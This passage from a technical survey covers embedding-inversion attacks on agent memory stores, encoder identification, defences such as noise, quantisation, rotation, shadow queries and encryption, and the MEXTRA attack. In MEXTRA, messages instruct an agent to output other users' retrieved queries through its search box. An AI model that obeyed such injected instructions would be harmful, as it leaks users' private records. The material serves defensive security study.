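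Vec2vec needs far more stolen vectors than the other attacks. Jha and colleagues found that the share of correct matches fell from 92% with a million vectors from the victim's encoder to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. The memories in the AgentPoison tests held between 700 and 23,000 records, so one agent's memory would probably be too small. A company that stores many customers' memories in one database could easily have enough.

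Training took one to seven days, and for one pair of unrelated encoders only three of fifteen attempts succeeded. Jha and colleagues could pick the best attempt by comparing translations with the correct embeddings. A real attacker doesn't have these and would have to judge by indirect signs. Both sets of training vectors also came from the same collection, so they covered a similar mix of topics. An attacker with stolen hospital vectors might need a lot of similar hospital text to get comparable results. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the neural translator with linear transformations, which ALGEN also uses.

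### Identifying the encoder

An attacker who finds out which encoder produced the stolen vectors may not need vec2vec. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, July 2026) shows how an attacker might identify the encoder by observing search results. This attack doesn't require stolen vectors, and it recovers no text.

The victim's system searches a public document collection and shows the documents it found. The attacker sets up the same search with each encoder on a list of candidates, sends the same query to all of them, and compares the results with the Jaccard index:

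J = (number of documents in both sets) / (number of documents in either set).

Suppose the victim's system returns documents A, B and C, and a candidate returns A, B and D. The two result sets share two of their four distinct documents, so J is 0.5 and the attacker rules out that candidate. The attacker continues until one candidate is left.

When each search returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions distinguished 13 open encoders. With five documents, 4,547 did, because longer lists are more likely to differ. Meaningless strings of letters also distinguished the encoders, probably because encoders place such unfamiliar input in different regions. In AnythingLLM, an application for searching one's own documents, the LLM generally refused to answer these strings, but the search still returned documents.

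The attack works only if the right encoder is on the list, and any difference between the two setups, such as how they split the documents, could lead the attacker to rule out that encoder. It also won't work directly on a private memory, since the attacker can't copy the records. But a company might use the same encoder for its public help pages and its assistant's memory, in which case the attacker could identify it from the help pages. An attacker who already has stolen vectors can shorten the list by counting the entries in each vector. Only one of the 13 encoders produced vectors with 2,560 entries.

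Raelijohn and colleagues state that every inversion attack they compare needs either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. They omit vec2vec, which needs neither, and list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, although ALGEN's formula for W also requires the matching texts.

### What each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the victim's encoder | Known pairs | Training | Text length in tests | Recovery |
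|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes, for every target | Millions, made by querying | Two models for each encoder | Up to 128 tokens | Often exact up to 32 tokens, mostly approximate beyond |
| ALGEN | Only to make pairs, if none have leaked | 1 to 8,000, with little gain after 2,000 | One reusable generator | Not stated; printed examples have under 30 words | Mostly approximate |
| ZSinvert | Yes, for every target | None | One reusable correction model | 16 to 128 tokens | Approximate |
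| Zero2Text | Yes, for every target | None at the start; about 2,180 made per target | None | Up to 32 tokens | Approximate |
| vec2vec | None | None, but at least tens of thousands of stolen vectors | Days for each pair of encoders | 64 tokens in training | Approximate, or only the topic |
| Embedding Inference Attack | Only through a search system that shows its results | None | None | Not applicable | Name of the encoder, no text |

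The last column matters as much as the requirements because the attacks that work without the victim's encoder threaten more systems but recover less from each record.

### The right topic with the wrong name

In one example from the ALGEN paper, the original text advertises flights from Hermosillo, a city in Mexico. The reconstruction is almost identical but advertises flights from Las Vegas, which it also places in Mexico. It scores high on a measure of shared words even though it gets the city wrong, the one detail that distinguishes this advertisement from similar ones.

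A memory record might read "Ms Keller has an appointment at an addiction clinic on 12 May." An exact reconstruction reveals who is being treated, where and when. An approximate one might read "Ms Weber has an appointment at an addiction clinic on 3 June."

If the vectors come from Ms Keller's personal assistant, the wrong name in the reconstruction hardly protects her. The attacker knows whose assistant it is, so the word "addiction" is enough to expose her. If the vectors come from a clinic's shared database, the attacker learns only that some patient has an appointment. But the error could harm a real Ms Weber if the attacker believes the reconstruction and publishes it.

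Other records, such as passwords and account numbers, are useful to an attacker only if every character is correct. For these, the attacks in this section are much less dangerous than vec2text, which recovered some passwords exactly.

LLM-based attacks can also add false details that sound plausible. Zero2Text correctly recovered the name and purpose of BACnet, a protocol for controlling building equipment. But it also added a claim that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the industry, which wasn't in the original excerpt. An attacker reading a stranger's records can't easily tell such additions from the real content.

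Access to the encoder would help with this, because the attacker could take the sentence about the clinic, insert each name from a list of likely patients, embed every version and keep the one closest to the stolen vector. The vectors might differ only slightly, but vec2text relies on equally small differences when it corrects a date or a town. Attackers using vec2vec, or ALGEN with leaked pairs alone, can't run this check against the original encoder unless they can identify it and it is publicly available. In that case, they could also train vec2text and try to recover the exact text.

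## Protecting stored embeddings

Attackers can often query the encoder, so developers have tried to change the stored vectors so that search still works but inversion fails. *TextCrafter* (2025) describes one such defence and frames the problem as two conflicting goals: making the attacker's reconstruction less similar to the original text and keeping the embeddings as useful as before.

BLEU and token F1 measure the first goal, as in the earlier tests. The usual measure for the second is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant records appear nearer the top of the first ten results. If a query has only one relevant record, the score is 1 when that record ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0 when it is not in the top ten.

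*TextCrafter* writes the first goal as

Sim(x, A(f)) ≤ τ − Δ,

where x is the text, f the protected embedding, A the attacker's decoder, τ the similarity that counts as a successful attack, and Δ a safety margin. A defence can meet this condition for one decoder and fail for another, which is what happened with noise.

### Gaussian noise

Morris and colleagues tested a simple defence against their own attack, vec2text, by adding random noise to every entry of each embedding. The noise came from a normal distribution with standard deviation λ. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* later tested ZSinvert at the same noise levels. The table shows the results of both attacks on the encoder GTR-base.

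| Noise λ | NDCG@10 | vec2text, BLEU | ZSinvert, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

At a noise level of λ = 0.01, retrieval quality fell by 2% and vec2text's BLEU score fell by 87%. Seputis and colleagues repeated the vec2text test on five text collections and also found that 0.01 best balanced retrieval quality and protection. They warn that the level needs careful tuning because a bad choice can easily harm retrieval. But ZSinvert recovered about as much with noise at 0.01 as without it, and *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* reports the same for three other encoders.

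The two attacks respond differently to noise because of the geometry of the embeddings. A GTR-base embedding has 768 entries and length 1. Noise of 0.01 per entry adds up to a vector of length 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28. Vec2text's corrector works from the difference between the stolen embedding and the embedding of its current guess. When their cosine similarity is 0.99, they are only √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14 apart, so the noise is about twice as large as the difference that should guide the next correction.

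A search is much less sensitive to the noise, because it measures each record only along the direction of the query. The noise shifts the score by about 0.01 in that direction, as in the test of MINJA with retrieval noise. ZSinvert also ranks texts by their similarity to a vector, so its scores shift just as little. Noise weak enough to keep the search working is therefore too weak to stop ZSinvert.

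ZSinvert rarely recovers exact wording even from clean vectors, so noise at 0.01 still offers some protection for passwords and account numbers. That protection may not last, because Morris and colleagues trained their inverter only on clean embeddings and suggest that training it on noisy ones might help. An attacker who can query the encoder can easily make such training data by adding noise to the embeddings it returns. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) proposes an attack for the harder case where the attacker never sees a clean embedding.

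Noise also does little to stop an attacker from testing likely names in the record about Ms Keller's clinic appointment. If the embeddings of two versions of the record, each with a different name, have a cosine similarity of 0.999, they are about 0.045 apart. Noise at 0.01 makes the attacker pick the wrong version only if it moves the vector more than half that distance towards the wrong version, which happens in about 1.3% of cases. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes the attacker knows the rest of the wording exactly, which few would.

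### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each number less precisely. Seputis and colleagues reduced every entry of GTR-base embeddings from 32 bits to 8. In one version, they divided by the largest entry m, multiplied by 127 and rounded to a whole number:

q = round(127 · e / m), restored as e′ = m · q / 127.

For the embedding (0.6, 0.8), m is 0.8. The first entry becomes 95, which restores to 0.598, and the second becomes 127, which restores to exactly 0.8. The table shows results before and after quantisation, separated by an arrow.

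| Collection | NDCG@10 | vec2text, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 → 0.281 | 59.1 → 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 → 0.206 | 38.5 → 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.246 → 0.245 | 63.1 → 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 → 0.844 | 35.9 → 27.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 → 0.256 | 56.6 → 24.2 |

A second rounding method gave almost the same results. Quantisation barely reduces retrieval quality and needs no tuning, but it protected Quora questions least. Of the texts tested, these short questions are the most similar to many memory records.

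The size of the drop is also hard to explain. If the largest entry of an embedding is 0.2, the possible values are about 0.0016 apart, and the typical rounding error is about 0.0005. The weakest noise in Morris and colleagues' test was twice that size and lowered BLEU only from 80 to 72. Unless GTR-base produces much larger entries, something besides rounding may have weakened the attack.

Even at 8 bits per dimension, an embedding can hold 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, about 13 times the 480 bits that a 32-token text needs at most. Seputis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the quantisation could train an inverter on quantised embeddings. The attacker would only have to round the training embeddings in the same way.

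### Differential privacy

Noise and quantisation come with no guarantee, whereas differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, whatever method they use. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a small ε and a tiny δ, every output is almost as likely for one text as for the other, so the attacker can't tell which of the two produced it.

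The difficulty is the amount of noise this takes. A standard formula for Gaussian noise, valid for ε below 1, is

σ = D · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε,

where D is the greatest distance between any two embeddings. For vectors of length 1, D can be as large as 2. With ε just under 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 per entry, or 97 times the level at which retrieval collapsed in the table above. A weaker guarantee might cover only pairs of texts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Their embeddings are at most 0.14 apart, but σ would still be about 0.69. Larger values of ε require less noise and give less protection.

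*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) also notes that adding noise to every dimension makes embeddings much less useful. Its method, SPARSE, identifies the dimensions most closely tied to a chosen private concept and concentrates the noise there. This should preserve more of the meaning, but someone has to decide in advance what is private. In the clinic record, that could be the name, the word "addiction" or both.

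### Secret scaling and secret rotation

A developer could instead transform the vectors with a secret that the attacker lacks. The simplest version multiplies every embedding by the same secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, treat this as equivalent to no defence, because the attacker can scale each vector back to length 1. For example, if the secret number is 5, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4). The attacker can calculate the new vector's length, which is 5, and divide by it to recover (0.6, 0.8).

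A secret rotation is harder to undo. The following is a mathematical argument, not a test result. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, so it preserves every dot product:

(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b.

Rotating every vector in the first section's invoice example by 90 degrees turns (x, y) into (−y, x). The query moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the benign record from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), and the planted record from (0.96, 0.28) to (−0.28, 0.96). The scores are still 0.80 and 0.96, so retrieval ranks the records the same way, but vec2text would now compare its guesses with a vector that points in a different direction from the original.

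The weakness is that a rotation is a linear map, like the one ALGEN computes between two encoders. Suppose the attacker knows the texts behind some of the stolen vectors and can embed those texts with the original encoder. Put the original embeddings in the rows of a matrix E and the stolen, rotated ones in the rows of F. Then

F = ERᵀ, so Rᵀ = E⁻¹F

once E has as many independent rows as the embedding has entries, which is 768 for GTR-base. ALGEN's map is only approximate, because two encoders don't arrange texts in exactly the same way. A rotation is exact, so the attacker could undo it completely and then run vec2text on the results. With fewer pairs, the attacker could still recover part of each vector.

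As with ALGEN, the attacker might collect these pairs by emailing the victim's assistant. Giving each user a separate rotation would help, since an attacker could learn nothing about one user's rotation from pairs in another user's memory. An attacker with no pairs but enough stolen vectors could still try vec2vec, because a rotation preserves the vectors' overall structure.

### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues' own defence, SHAQ, replaces the embedding of each document with embeddings of short queries that a user might type to find it. An LLM, QwQ-32B, writes ten of these "shadow queries" for each document. The system embeds them, stores them in random order, and keeps a separate list of which query belongs to which document. When a user's query matches a shadow query, the system uses that list to find the document.

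The researchers tested SHAQ against the vec2text attack on ten text collections, with documents cut to 32 tokens, and compared it with Gaussian noise at 0.01. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the reconstruction and the original document, from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over the ten collections.

| Defence | ROUGE-1 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.395 | 0.429 |
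| SHAQ | 0.271 | 0.415 |
| SHAQ, adaptive attack | 0.338 | 0.415 |

SHAQ hid more than noise did but reduced retrieval quality slightly more. The effect varied by dataset, with NDCG@10 falling from 0.412 to 0.337 on ArguAna but rising from 0.243 to 0.281 on SciFact. The gain on SciFact was larger with complete documents, but the researchers couldn't test the attack on those because their inverter handles only 32 tokens.

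In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows how SHAQ works. They take one stolen vector, find the nine most similar to it, invert all ten, and ask the same LLM to piece the document together. On three of the ten collections, this recovered more words than the ordinary attack did from noisy embeddings. The attacker still has trouble telling which vectors belong to the same document, because queries about different aspects of it may lie far apart. They would not have this problem if the list linking queries to documents leaked as well.

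SHAQ doesn't seem to prevent inversion. By the same measure, the shadow queries shared about 0.276 of their words with the documents, so an attacker who recovered one perfectly would score about as high as vec2text did. This is a strength, because the defence doesn't depend on a particular attack's weaknesses. Even a better inverter can recover no more than the shadow query from its vector.

But a shadow query may contain private information. For Ms Keller's record, a natural shadow query would be "When is Ms Keller's appointment at the addiction clinic?", which reveals everything except the date. Across the ten collections, the shadow queries for a document together contained 48% to 80% of its tokens. The share was highest for the short Quora questions, so SHAQ suits long documents better than the one-sentence facts that Mem0 stores. It also requires an LLM call for each new record and ten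 times as many vectors.

### Searching encrypted vectors

Encryption can hide the vectors from the server completely, but the server then needs a way to search them. Morris and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Kim, Lee and Oh to compare text embeddings with homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a typical arrangement, the user's device holds the secret key:

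1. The device embeds each memory record, encrypts the embedding and uploads it.
2. For a search, the device encrypts the embedding of the query and sends it to the server.
3. The server multiplies and adds the encrypted entries, which gives an encrypted dot product for each record.
4. The device decrypts these scores, picks the k highest and requests those records, whose text is also encrypted.

Apart from small rounding errors, the scores are the same as in an ordinary search, so retrieval quality hardly changes. An intruder on the server gets nothing that vec2text or ZSinvert could use. Anyone with access to the server can still see how many records there are, when the user searches and, unless the system hides it, which records the device requests. Over time, they could notice that the device often requests the same records together.

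Searching encrypted vectors takes much more computation than searching unencrypted ones. An ordinary vector store can use an index to skip most records, but this server can't identify which encrypted vectors are close to the query, so it has to process them all. With 10,000 records of 768 entries, one search takes 7.68 million multiplications, each far slower than a multiplication on unencrypted numbers. Some schemes reduce the number of operations by packing many entries into one encrypted block. The delay depends heavily on the scheme, the hardware and the size of the memory.

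A personal agent may have few enough embeddings that the server doesn't need to search them. At 768 dimensions and four bytes per dimension, 10,000 embeddings take up about 31 megabytes, so the user's device can download the encrypted store, decrypt it and search it locally.

Where the key is kept matters more than which encryption scheme a developer chooses. If the key is on the agent's server, an intruder there can decrypt the memory. Ordinary disk encryption protects the vectors if the disk is stolen, but not if someone breaks into the live service, because a running database decrypts the vectors to search them.

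### MEXTRA: asking the agent for its records

Even perfect encryption stops protecting a record when the agent retrieves it, because the model has to read the text. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack that exploits this. As in MINJA, the attacker shares a memory with other users, but wants to read their past queries instead of planting records. The attacker sends only ordinary messages to the agent and never sees a vector.

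Each attack message tells the agent to output the earlier user queries that the memory search has just placed in its prompt, and to prioritize this over its normal task. It also tells the agent to return the queries through a channel it already uses. For example, the shopping agent RAP doesn't write free text to the user, so the attacker has it type the old queries into the shop's search box. Each message can reveal only the few records that its own search retrieves, so the attacker uses GPT-4 to generate many variations.

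The researchers tested MEXTRA on EHRAgent, the agent for patient records, and on RAP. Both ran on GPT-4o with 200 records in memory. With 30 messages, the attacker extracted 50 different queries from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP, or 25% and 13% of the memory. EHRAgent revealed every retrieved query in response to 83% of the messages, and RAP did so for 87% of them. The main limit was that different messages often retrieved the same records. Without the instruction about the output channel, the attacker got only 36 queries from EHRAgent and 6 from RAP.

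EHRAgent normally compares queries by edit distance, which counts changes in spelling, and retrieves four records. RAP compares embeddings and retrieves three. The table shows how many queries the attacker extracted when the researchers changed these and other settings.

| Setting | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal settings, 30 messages | 50 | 26 |
| Search by edit distance | 50 | 46 |
| Search by embeddings | 20 | 26 |
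| 1 record retrieved per message | 8 | 11 |
| 5 records retrieved per message | 59 | 32 |
| 50 records in memory | 31 | 18 |
| 500 records in memory | 59 | 34 |
| 50 messages adapted to the search method | 72 | 49 |

Embedding search leaked less because messages with the same meaning tend to retrieve the same records, even when worded differently. An attacker who knows this can start each message with a different topic, such as a type of product. On RAP, 50 such messages retrieved 84 different records, of which the attacker extracted 49. Messages that varied only in wording retrieved 35.

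Wang, He and colleagues conclude that larger memories carry a higher risk. Larger memories did leak more queries, but they leaked a smaller share of their records. On EHRAgent, the share fell from 62% of 50 records to 12% of 500. The choice of LLM mattered less. On RAP, GPT-4 leaked 23 queries and Llama 3 leaked 17, although Llama 3 succeeded in only 8% of its shopping tasks. These models are now old, and newer ones might refuse more often. The tests also kept the memory fixed and gave the agents no protection against the attack.

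### Access control and deletion

The defences for stored vectors don't stop MEXTRA, because it gets records from the answers of an agent that is allowed to search. Access control can help with both problems. If the database returns only records that the current user may read, other people's queries never reach the prompt. Wang, He and colleagues note that their agents kept all users' records together and that separating users and sessions would limit the damage. The database must enforce this rule, because a line in the system prompt would leave enforcement to the same model that MEXTRA manipulates.

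Separation also leaves each agent with fewer useful records, as in the SAFE-Mem test. It wouldn't have stopped Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, because that attack sent out conversations the user was allowed to see.

Few accounts should be able to export embeddings, since an agent needs only the text of a few matching records. The database should also withhold exact similarity scores from untrusted users, who could use them to recover a vector without breaking into the store. If embeddings have 768 dimensions, a user who has 768 queries with linearly independent embeddings, and learns the exact dot product of each with the same record, can find the record's vector by solving 768 linear equations.

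Deleting records reduces what either kind of attacker can take, but not in proportion to the number deleted. Cutting EHRAgent's memory from 500 records to 50 would have reduced the number of extracted queries only from 59 to 31. Complete deletion has to remove a record's text, its embedding, any shadow queries, and any summaries or copies the agent made from it. Deletion doesn't protect vectors already stolen, which may become easier to read as inversion attacks improve.
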